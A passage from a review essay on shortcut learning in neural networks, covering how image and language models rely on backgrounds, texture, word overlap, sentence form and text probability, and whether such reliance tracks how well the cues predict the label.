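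The most useful experiment for the adaptive reading changed how well the background predicted the object. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images with random backgrounds, which gave no information about the object. The network scored only 15 per cent on backgrounds alone. On test images with random backgrounds, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than a network trained on the original photographs, but it did worse on the original photographs. As with the repainted images, the network did not learn to rely on a cue that was uninformative in training. Its lower accuracy on the original photographs also indicates that their backgrounds help to identify the objects.

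The validity of background cues does not fully explain how much a network relies on them. The network trained on all of ImageNet relied on the background less than half as much as the one trained on nine classes, although their training photographs of dogs and fish, including the scenery, were much the same. Xiao and colleagues looked for the reason but left the question open. Changing the amount of training data, from a quarter of the usual set to four times as much, made no noticeable difference to the gap, and splitting the nine classes into 144 narrower ones reduced it by only 2.3 points.

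Networks with higher overall accuracy tended to be better at classifying images from backgrounds alone and harder to mislead with the wrong background. This looks more like a gradual improvement in using both object and background than a heuristic that relies on one cue and ignores the rest.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

Pasted images are artificial and can show scenes that are rarely photographed, such as a dog in mid-ocean. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) studied real changes of scenery in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. Their paper opens with three photographs of cows that they gave to a commercial recognition service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. For a third cow, also by the sea, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". These examples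 illustrate the problem, but three photographs can't show how often the service fails or how much of the failure is due to missing grass.

Their main experiment is better evidence. It used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal sets off a heat or motion sensor. The scenery in front of each camera stays nearly the same, and no photographer chooses the shot. The data consisted of 57,868 images of 15 classes of animal from 20 locations in the American Southwest. Beery and colleagues trained networks on pictures from ten locations, then tested them on pictures from the same locations on other days and from nine new locations. They repeated the experiment with images cropped to the animal.

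| | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error more than doubled at new locations, as expected if the networks had learned cues specific to particular places. Each camera recorded a different mix of species, so recognising the place would have helped a network identify the animal, much as recognising the hospital helped with predicting pneumonia. Beery and colleagues did not measure how well location alone predicts species, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

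Cropping cut the difference in error between old and new locations from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error was still 2.4 times as high at the new ones. Background therefore probably accounts for some of the gap, but not all of it. A rectangular crop still contains a little background, and the new locations also had different lighting and sometimes a different type of camera. Whatever the cause, a network that does well only where it was trained is of limited use to biologists, who want to put up cameras in new places without labelling thousands of pictures first. *WildIng* (2026) uses the same collection, together with photographs from the Serengeti, to test recognition across geographical regions.

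### Models trained on images and text

Many newer vision models, including CLIP, learn from images paired with text. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, CLIP came closest to people when local shape was missing, but Zaazou and Thomas (2026) report in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* that the image-processing parts of CLIP and of a newer model, SigLIP 2, remain vulnerable to correlations between objects and backgrounds. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on questions about real images and found that even the best frequently relied on misleading correlations. Further training on synthetic examples helped the models with kinds of correlation that were not in that training, which suggests that the problem is at least partly correctable.

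It is harder to judge whether a model is using a cue reasonably when the cue is the background. If an object on a kitchen counter is blurred, a guess based on the kitchen may be the best anyone could do. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) criticizes existing tests because they often give one overall score, without separating answers supported by the object from answers prompted by its surroundings. A model that uses the kitchen only when the object is unclear is making reasonable use of context, unlike one that reports a kettle on a plainly empty counter because the scene is a kitchen.

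Zaazou and Thomas studied the extreme case in which the object and background always match. They used Waterbirds, a collection of water and land birds pasted onto pictures of water or land, and trained on a version in which every water bird was on water and every land bird on land. As with the stars and moons, nothing in the training pictures favoured using the bird over the background. Their method still classified more than 90 per cent of birds correctly in the worst-performing combination of bird and background, because they had first used synthetic images to teach the model to separate objects from backgrounds. This gave the model a preference for objects that it could not have learned from the training pictures alone.

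## Word overlap and sentence form in language models

Measuring how well texture or scenery predicts a label takes an elaborate experiment, because images have no natural units to count. With text, researchers can often count the training examples that support a rule and those that contradict it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used such counts to predict which shortcuts language models would learn, then built a test to check their predictions. Their study is therefore a good test of the adaptive reading for a model trained on one well-defined task. The reading is harder to assess for models trained on much of the internet, because it is less clear what their environment is.

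### Three rules for judging an inference

The task in this study is natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The second method fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

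McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn three rules of this kind.

| Rule | Answers "entailment" when the hypothesis is | Premise and hypothesis for which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words in the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." |
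| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." |

They then counted the relevant cases in MNLI, a collection of 392,702 training pairs for which crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. The last column shows the cue validity calculated from their counts.

| Rule | Supporting cases | Contradicting cases | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
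| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 0.89 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 0.95 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 0.95 |

With three possible labels, guessing would be right about a third of the time, so all three rules are good cues. But the counts are nested, so the figures for lexical overlap include all the subsequence cases. Without those, 884 cases support the lexical-overlap rule and 189 contradict it, which lowers its validity to 0.82.

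Many of the contradicting cases are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn to answer "contradiction" for these and use overlap for everything else. A model that got all of the other 128 wrong would lose only about 0.03 percentage points of accuracy on the training set, so learning a better rule for them would improve its accuracy by almost nothing.

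### BERT and people on HANS

The test set is called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a name it shares with the horse Clever Hans. For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence patterns for which the rule gives the right answer and five for which it doesn't, and generated 1,000 pairs from each pattern. Each rule therefore has a validity of exactly 0.5 on its part of HANS. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that kept every sentence plausible, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just for being absurd.

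"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models, of which BERT was the best known. BERT was pretrained on a large body of text and then trained on MNLI, where it scored 84 per cent on the matched test set. On HANS, where guessing would score 50 per cent, its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the word-overlap rule gave the right answer.

| Rule | BERT's accuracy where the rule works | BERT's accuracy where the rule fails |
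|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The other three models never exceeded 11 per cent on any of the sets where a rule fails.

Crowd workers averaged 76 per cent on a sample of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97 per cent. The crowd workers' average excludes 105 of the 200 participants, who had failed simple control questions. The rest were about as accurate when the correct answer was entailment (75 per cent) as when it was not (77 per cent), so they were probably not relying on the three rules. BERT was much more accurate than they were when the rules gave the correct answer. But the subsequence rule sometimes misleads people too. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some participants in an earlier experiment said that Jerry had played the violin.

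BERT probably could have used word order. Another researcher had found that BERT was good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet it scored 0 per cent on pairs such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". McCoy and colleagues conclude that training on MNLI had not taught BERT how this knowledge bears on inference. After retraining with HANS-like examples, BERT got nearly everything on HANS right, and its MNLI score rose from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent. BERT could therefore learn a better rule than the shortcut, but the rule gave it almost no advantage on MNLI.

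This is good evidence for the adaptive reading, because the researchers had predicted the errors from the structure of the training data. Validity explains less well how much BERT relied on each rule. As expected, BERT followed the subsequence rule more often than the less valid lexical-overlap rule, but it also followed the subsequence rule more often than the constituent rule, which is equally valid. The sentence patterns may also differ in difficulty, so these few scores cannot settle whether validity determines reliance.

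A more recent run in *UNMASK* (2026) confirms the basic result for BERT. The model scored 84.6 per cent on MNLI and 9.5 per cent on the lexical-overlap pairs where the rule fails, with a reported spread of 0.2 percentage points for the first score and 9.8 for the second. This suggests that models with almost equal accuracy on a matched test can differ considerably in how much they rely on overlap. If so, the training data do not fully determine the rule a model learns.

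Overlap is a good cue in MNLI partly because of how people write examples. Someone who needs a sentence that follows from another can drop or rearrange a few words, but writing a false one using only the same words is harder. McCoy and colleagues suspect that any collection made in this way would favour their three rules. Similarly, according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words predict contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

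Data designers can weaken such cues, though not easily. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a set of inference problems about Southeast Asian culture, tests a rule that looks only at how many words two sentences share. The rule answers "entailment" for high overlap, "contradiction" for medium and "neutral" for low. Its weighted F1 score, which reflects both missed and false answers, was 57 per cent before the researchers filtered the data. After filtering, it was still 54 per cent on the normal version and 40 per cent on the hard version.

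### Is a predictive word legitimate evidence?

Most film reviews that contain the word "amazing" are positive, so a model that classifies reviews can improve its score by responding to that word. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that it should not be able to. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader would not go by the word alone. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature carries information about the label. With two labels, y = 0 and y = 1, this means that for every feature x

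p(y = 1 | x) = 0.5

The left-hand side is the share of cases containing x that have label 1. Gardner and colleagues call the feature an artefact if the data depart from this condition. By this definition, every useful single-word cue is an artefact, however well it predicts.

They explain such artefacts with a simple model of biased data collection. Suppose "amazing" would be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but people discard a share r of the negative ones that contain it. For every positive review with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the share of positive reviews becomes

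p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (2 − r)

If people discard half the negative examples, two-thirds of the remaining reviews with "amazing" are positive. Collecting more data the same way makes this estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

Gardner and colleagues also provide a statistical test for artefacts, which takes account of how often a word appears. If a word appears n times and a share p̂ of those cases has a given label, compared with an expected share p₀, the test calculates

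z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

SNLI, an older collection of inference problems, has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3. A word that appears 10,000 times and has one label in 36 per cent of cases gets a z of about 5.7, while a word that appears 100 times and has one label in half of them gets only 3.5. Because Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, they set a strict threshold of about 5, which only the more common of these two words passes. They found a very large number of words above the threshold, including "for", "to", "there" and "near".

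To check whether models use these words, the researchers gave the models a single word in one sentence slot and left the other slot empty. For a model trained on SNLI, the average probability of the label associated with a word was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for words with high z values than for words with low ones. For a model trained on a different collection, the difference was 2.2 points. The results suggest that models pick up many weak cues. But the test used only single words, and in an ordinary pair of sentences, other words might override a word's effect.

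Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition treats very different cues alike. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive opinion in sentences such as "The pizza was amazing". Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the opinion unchanged, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. One can also easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who think "amazing" is an insult.

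He makes the point precisely with an artificial set of reviews, half about pizza and half about sushi. The four combinations have these probabilities.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α) / 4 | (1 − α) / 4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α) / 4 | (1 + α) / 4 |

The number α measures how strongly the reviewers prefer pizza to sushi, and the validity of "pizza" as a cue to a positive review is (1 + α) / 2. If α is 0.8, the validity is 0.9. Among reviewers who prefer sushi just as strongly, α is −0.8 and the validity falls to 0.1. A word such as "delicious" can remain a good cue in both groups because its link to praise comes from its meaning.

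A word can also affect the opinion a sentence expresses without predicting that opinion by itself. Suppose four sentences are equally common: "It was great", "It wasn't great", "It was disappointing" and "It wasn't disappointing". Half the sentences with "great" are positive, as are half of those with "wasn't", so neither word predicts the opinion. But changing either word reverses it. Gardner and colleagues' condition is met only when the frequencies balance this exactly, which almost never happens in real text. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) supports the distinction between features that affect the label and features that only accompany it, and argues that the first kind is more common in language tasks.

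Eisenstein's definition is better for judging whether a cue will last. He argues that word frequencies change more readily from one setting to another than word meanings do, which resembles the difference between the copyright tag on the horse photographs and the grass under cows. However, his method requires someone to know enough about language to say which changes to a text should not change its label. This can be hard with word overlap. Replacing "doctor" in a hypothesis with either "physician" or "plumber" reduces the overlap by the same amount, but "physician" preserves the inference while "plumber" usually changes it.

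The disagreement is also partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word "amazing" helps sort reviews. They object only to treating reliance on it as evidence that a machine understands language. A defender of the adaptive reading can agree with both points.

### Models that predict text

A large language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, a task called autoregression, using a huge body of text mostly from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that this task itself leaves a bias, even though such broad data might be expected to remove shortcuts because a rule that works in one collection will fail in others. They start from the problem a system developed to solve, as biologists do when they explain why birds that store thousands of seeds have better spatial memories than related birds that do not. They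 also compare language models to people, whose taste for fat was useful when food was scarce but is harmful when fatty food is plentiful. Their approach is close to the adaptive reading, but they apply it to a whole training task instead of a single cue.

Their main prediction is that a model will do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even if probability is irrelevant to the task. One example is decoding rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet. The most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

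P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term is how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common that answer is as text. A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a fit of zero, so it wouldn't matter how common the answers were. But if an imperfect decoder gives the correct, unusual sentence a fit five times better than that of a wrong, ordinary one, and the ordinary one is 100 times more common, the product is 20 times larger for the wrong sentence.

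McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks. They took 100 sentences from a news service, made them less probable by replacing some words, and then made them even less probable by shuffling the words. The figures below are for GPT-4.

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |

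The errors also look like guesses at ordinary text. When the cipher shifted letters by 12 places, GPT-4 turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The models could spell almost all of 1,000 test words, so an inability to spell does not explain the failures.

A person reading a smudged letter would also use the likelihood of each word, and this would usually help, because the probability of the text in an ordinary message is a valid cue to what the writer meant. Shuffled sentences make this cue useless, much as random backgrounds do in photographs, and GPT-4's accuracy falls, as the adaptive interpretation would predict.

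McCoy and colleagues also found that models did better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. GPT-4 scored 42 per cent when translating into the most common form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23 per cent for a rare variant. It correctly calculated the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula, (9/5)x + 32, for x = 328, but got (7/5)x + 31 wrong. These results fit the general argument about training, but they are weaker evidence of cue use, since a model may have had too little training on the rare task.

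McCoy and colleagues claim that improbable cases are harder for models, not that models cannot solve them. They also leave out the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), justifies this omission because next-word prediction makes up most of the training. Leaving it out was more reasonable for GPT-4 than for models that developers later trained heavily to reason.

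Some of these results soon failed to hold for one such model, o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in hidden steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that it did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. When forming acronyms, for example, it scored 100 per cent using the first letter of each word and 99.9 per cent using the second. A difference reappeared in harder tests, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. The model also used far more hidden text for the rare versions of two tasks, even when it was just as accurate.

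The effect of answer probability persisted more clearly. On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It did better than earlier models overall, but still showed the effect on all four tasks used to test for it. These results show that one round of training for reasoning reduced the effect without removing it. They date from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since, so they are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail.

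### Sentence form as a cue to the subject

Models may also learn links between the form of a sentence and its topic. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, define form as a sequence of parts of speech. If most questions built like "Where is Paris located?" are about geography, a model could answer from the form and the name, largely ignoring the other words. In one example, a model still answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same form.

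To test this under controlled conditions, they trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 statements of fact. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence form, so form predicted the type of fact perfectly. They then tested the models with the usual form for a fact and with a form that belonged to another type, and also varied the wording. The results below are for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

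| Wording | Usual form | Form from another type of fact |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The models depended on sentence form. Accuracy stayed high when antonyms reversed the meaning, but fell by about half when the original wording was put into another type's form. Model size made little difference to this drop, and the smallest model fell from 93 to 42 per cent. Random words, however, reduced accuracy to 13 per cent in the largest model and to no more than 25 per cent in the others, so the answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not typical of this experiment.

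The design also made it reasonable for the models to use sentence form. To avoid giving away the subject, Shaib and colleagues wrote vague statements, such as one linking two names by "an established relationship". If asked what Paris has an established relationship with, a person could reasonably answer France, Europe or the Seine. Sentence form was the only part of the wording that indicated which type of fact the researchers wanted. When they put a country fact into the form used for genres, the model had some reason to answer with a genre, but they marked it wrong for not naming a country. This looks like sensible use of a cue whose validity was 1.00 in training.

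Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models they had not trained. They used tasks from FlanV2, a collection that presents each task in a fixed set of forms. For questions about the sentiment of tweets, replacing words with synonyms gave the following accuracy.

| Model | "In-domain" forms | "Cross-domain" forms |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% |
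| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% | 33% |

The researchers could not count how often each sentence form had appeared with each subject in training. Instead, they classed a form as in-domain for a question if the model answered the question's original wording correctly, and as cross-domain if it did not. But a model that fails with one wording will often fail with a close synonym, whatever the reason. The table therefore shows that the first three models were consistently sensitive to wording, but it doesn't establish that they had linked sentence form with subject.

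Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models. On another task, GPT-4o scored 89 per cent on in-domain forms when the instructions contained random words, but 44 per cent when they contained synonyms. This difference is hard to explain with any simple account of cue use.

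### Which text is the environment?

For BERT on MNLI, the environment was defined well enough that a researcher could go through the training pairs, calculate the validity of word overlap as a cue, and predict where the model would fail. BERT's history also included earlier training on general text, which probably helped it do better than the other models when overlap was misleading.

A large language model has a much less definite environment. Developers often do not disclose the training text, and even with access to all of it, a cue's validity would depend on which cases one counts. An ordinary sentence is a far better guess than a shuffled one across the whole internet, but it may be no better among the answers to puzzles about reversing shuffled lists. The request should indicate which set of cases matters, and GPT-4's errors suggest that it narrowed down the set imperfectly. The adaptive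 reading can describe such an error as a habit suited to text in general, but it needs an additional theory to predict when a model will treat a request as a special case.

Later training makes errors even harder to predict. McCoy and colleagues say that o1-preview's results fit their approach because training for reasoning explains the improvement and training on text explains the remaining bias. But if the bias had disappeared, they could have attributed that to training for reasoning too. Without an estimate of how strongly each kind of training affects a model, the approach predicts the direction of an error better than its size, and it may not predict whether the error will persist after further training.

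The environment is therefore known well enough to predict differences that hold across most written text, such as that a model will be less likely to produce a correct answer when that answer is improbable, but not to predict how much a given model will rely on word overlap or sentence form for a particular request. With open models, researchers could run a stricter test by counting how often a cue is right in the training text and publishing the error rates they expect before running the model.

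## Whether networks weight cues by how well they predict

The adaptive reading implies that networks should rely on cues according to their validity. Artificial data allow the clearest test of this because, unlike with the text used to train a large language model, researchers can set a cue's validity, calculate how much weight it should get, and check how much weight a network gives it.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues ran this test with two cues in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023). The core cue, which the intended rule would use, was more valid, but the shortcut cue was more available, meaning easier to extract.

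### How much weight a cue deserves

Each cue had a numerical value whose sign indicated one of two classes. Within a class, the values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ for the positive class and −μ for the negative class. A cue's validity is how often its sign is right, and it increases with μ. The core cue always had a validity of 0.90, which requires a μ of 1.28. The researchers varied the validity of the shortcut cue, and one setting was 0.85, which requires a μ of 1.04.

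The two cues also share some of their errors, with a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If the core cue is misleadingly low for a positive example, the shortcut cue probably is too. The best possible classifier allows for this by subtracting from each cue the part that the other already supplies:

shortcut weight ∝ 1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.27

core weight ∝ 1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04 = 0.66

The ideal classifier therefore relies partly on the shortcut. If the shortcut cue has a value of +1.5 and the core cue −0.5, the weighted sum is 0.27 × 1.5 − 0.66 × 0.5, or about +0.08, so the classifier predicts the class that the shortcut indicates.

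The shortcut's ideal weight falls to zero when its μ is 0.77, which corresponds to a validity of about 0.78. Below that, its ideal weight is negative because its only remaining use is to cancel errors it shares with the core cue. This happens even though the shortcut is still right far more often than chance.

The same figures give the accuracy of any weighted sum on new cases from the same source.

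| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shortcut cue alone | 85.0% |
| Ideal weights, but swapped between the cues | 88.7% |
| Core cue alone | 90.0% |
| Equal weights | 90.2% |
| Ideal weights | 90.7% |

Equal weights score only half a percentage point below the ideal, so a matched test could easily miss moderate over-reliance on the shortcut. Take-the-best, which would use only the core cue, also does nearly as well.

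Hermann and colleagues therefore measured reliance directly. They trained networks on 3,200 examples, then tested them on 900 artificial cases that combined 30 values of one cue with 30 values of the other. With the network's answers coded as +1 and −1, their measure amounts to

reliance = |average of answer × sign of shortcut| − |average of answer × sign of core|

Reliance is 1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core cue. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the ideal classifier. This is fair to the adaptive reading, because relying on the shortcut as much as the ideal classifier does is not counted as bias.

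### Magnifying a cue

The networks received each example as a list of 100 numbers. Hermann and colleagues placed each cue along its own random direction in this 100-dimensional space and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant, such as 64. This adds no information, like recording a length in millimetres instead of metres. The ideal classifier would divide the shortcut's weight by 64 and give the same answers as before.

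When both cues had a validity of 0.90, networks with eight layers relied more on the magnified one. With enough magnification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less valid than the other cue. One example network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The pattern also appeared when the correlation between the cues was 0.4 or 0.8.

The bias was nearly absent in linear networks, which only compute weighted sums. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, whether the units blocked negative values (ReLU) or flattened large ones (tanh). When the shortcut had a validity of 0.85 and was magnified 64 times, the bias grew with the number of layers.

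There are other ways to make a cue easier to extract besides magnifying it. In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues passed the core cue through more layers of random calculations than the shortcut, and networks preferred the shortcut. They also drew the cues as a circle and a square, using each shape's colour to represent its cue's value. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the circle when the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, even if the circle was the less valid cue.

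These results are strong evidence against the claim that networks weight cues by validity. Linear networks learned nearly the right weights, so the training examples contained enough information to find them. The deeper networks could have represented the same rule but learned a worse one.

### Why scale matters to a nonlinear network

Hermann and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Such a network learns roughly as if it predicted the label of each new case from the labels of similar training cases. A function called the neural tangent kernel measures this similarity. The network's output can be written as a sum of the kernel's basic patterns, called eigenfunctions.

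A linear network has only one pattern here. Making a cue slightly larger changes the pattern's strength but not its shape, so neither cue has more influence than the other on the shape of the output. A ReLU network has two patterns with different shapes, and magnifying a cue changes the mixture. The researchers show that the more influential cue is the one with the larger value of

magnification × μ

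If the shortcut has a validity of 0.85 and the core cue 0.90, the network relies more on the shortcut once its magnification is more than 1.28 / 1.04, or about 1.24, times that of the core cue. Validity still matters, but a modest advantage in magnification can outweigh it.

The theory is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler curve and assumes very little scatter within each class, whereas the scatter in the experiments was about as large as the class means. The two influences are identical until the ninth derivative, so the difference may be tiny. The result for linear networks also depends on the measure. Their single pattern already gives a magnified cue more weight, but the measure captures only changes in the pattern's shape. The experiments are better evidence that linear networks are nearly unbiased.

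Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to the assumption of little scatter and find that linear networks can rely on shortcuts too. In their model, training examples form clusters, and most examples belong to clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the weight that a trained network gives to a cluster's direction is, apart from its sign,

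w = πm / (V + πm²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average scatter. If m is 1 and V is 0.5, a cluster with 45 per cent of the examples gets a weight of 0.47, while one with 5 per cent gets 0.09. If V is 0.001 instead, both weights are close to 1. Rare examples therefore lose influence when the data are scattered, as real images are.

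This does not contradict the finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased. The formula gives the best weights a linear rule can achieve for squared error on the training distribution, so the resulting reliance would be largely justified by Hermann and colleagues' measure. The adaptive reading can explain shortcuts that arise because the supporting examples are much more common, but it has more difficulty explaining a preference that arises from multiplying a cue by 64.

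Lim and colleagues also measured availability in real images, defining it as how closely a way of labelling the images matches the patterns a network learns fastest. On two standard collections, one of birds and one of celebrities' faces, shortcut labels were more available than the true labels. This result is less surprising because the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions. In a cleaner test, which used handwritten digits with a patch in the corner, the patch became more available as its width grew from one pixel to seven.

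Both theories treat the kernel as fixed, although the patterns in a real network change as it learns. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, report that a network trained on coloured digits learned colour first and later relied mainly on the digits' shapes. Adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, while using fewer examples for each weight update reduced it. The noise may have made shapes harder to recognise than colours, but the number of examples per update does not affect the validity of either cue.

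### Equally valid cues in a regular order

As with the stars and moons, validity cannot predict which of several equally valid cues a network will use. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) studied this choice with pictures of simple objects that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. In the training pictures, each of the four cues identified the class perfectly. In the test pictures, the cues conflicted. A small blue triangle, for example, might have the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3.

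The researchers trained three very different kinds of network ten times each, from different starting points. All three used colour almost exclusively. One, a ResNet-20, also relied slightly on size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks used size instead.

To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could learn to label the pictures by that cue with less than 1 per cent training error.

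| Cue | Adjustable values needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

This matches the order in which the ResNet-20 used the cues. The proposed reason is that many more settings of a network's adjustable values produce simple rules than complex ones. According to earlier work that the researchers cite, the chance that randomly chosen settings produce a rule f has an upper limit of roughly

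2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the rule's complexity and a and b are constants. Training is therefore more likely to end at a simple rule.

Scimeca and colleagues checked this by taking networks that already used a particular cue, disturbing their parameters and retraining them on the ambiguous pictures. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while those that had used other cues drifted towards colour as the disturbances grew. Shape was slightly more stable than size in this test, so the order was not exactly the same.

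The preference was weaker for photographs of faces. Networks tended to use ethnicity more than gender, and gender more than age, but none of the three fully explained their answers, so they were probably also using a cue the researchers had not labelled. The preference for ethnicity is troubling because an employer or a bank could easily have training data in which ethnicity predicts the label as well as a legitimate cue does.

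Take-the-best also checks cues in a fixed order, but it ranks them by validity, as does the version that *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) derives from a theory of inference under uncertainty. The order that Scimeca and colleagues found runs from easy to difficult, which would match a ranking by validity only if the easier cues happened to be more valid.

### Birds, smiles and backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues looked for the same effect in natural images. They trained ResNet-18s on 1,200 pictures from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The type of bird matched the label 99 per cent of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background matched the label more often, accuracy rose on test pictures where bird and background agreed and fell where they conflicted. Both changes were much larger than an ideal classifier would show. Networks trained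 to predict whether people had labelled a celebrity's face as attractive relied on smiles in a similar way.

This is weaker evidence than the experiments with lists of numbers, because the ideal classifier is given the exact type of bird and background in each picture, whereas the network has to infer them from pixels. If the network can recognise the type of bird only 80 per cent of the time, the bird cue gives it the right answer in about 79 per cent of cases, and a background with a validity of 0.90 is a better guide. The apparent bias may partly be a sensible response to poor recognition of birds.

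The researchers also changed the pictures while keeping the background's nominal validity constant. The networks relied more on the bird when it was larger, when parts of the background were missing or grey, and when the background was blurred or noisy. The effects also appeared in classifiers built on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Availability therefore matters in more realistic images too, although blurring or removing scenery probably also makes it harder to tell water from land, and so reduces how well the background predicts the label in practice.

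### Texture at 27 to 1

Experiments that vary only a cue's validity give the adaptive reading more support. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid artificial textures over the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They assigned a texture to each of the ten classes. Each image carried its own class's texture with a probability the researchers chose, and otherwise carried the texture of one of the other nine classes.

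At a validity of 0.75, a cat carries the cat texture 75 per cent of the time and a dog carries it 0.25 / 9, or 2.8 per cent, of the time. The texture is therefore 27 times as likely on a cat as on a dog or any other single class. At a validity of 0.10, it is equally likely on every class.

Park and colleagues tested two kinds of classifier on images where object and texture conflicted. The first was a simple classifier trained on fixed features from networks that had already been trained on other images. The second was a whole network trained end to end on the textured images. Some answers matched neither the object nor the texture.

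| Texture validity | Odds for its class | Fixed features: object | Fixed features: texture | End to end: object | End to end: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 to 1 | 57% | 5% | 31% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 3 to 1 | 55% | 10% | 24% | 29% |
| 0.50 | 9 to 1 | 51% | 18% | 15% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 27 to 1 | 45% | 29% | 9% | 75% |
| 1.00 | always right | 11% | 86% | 0% | 100% |

In both groups, reliance on texture rose steadily with its validity, as the adaptive reading predicts. When texture carried no information, the classifiers chose it about as often as they would have if their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Degrading the training images did not prevent reliance on texture as long as it remained perfectly predictive, and classifiers on fixed features still chose it in 77 per cent of conflicts.

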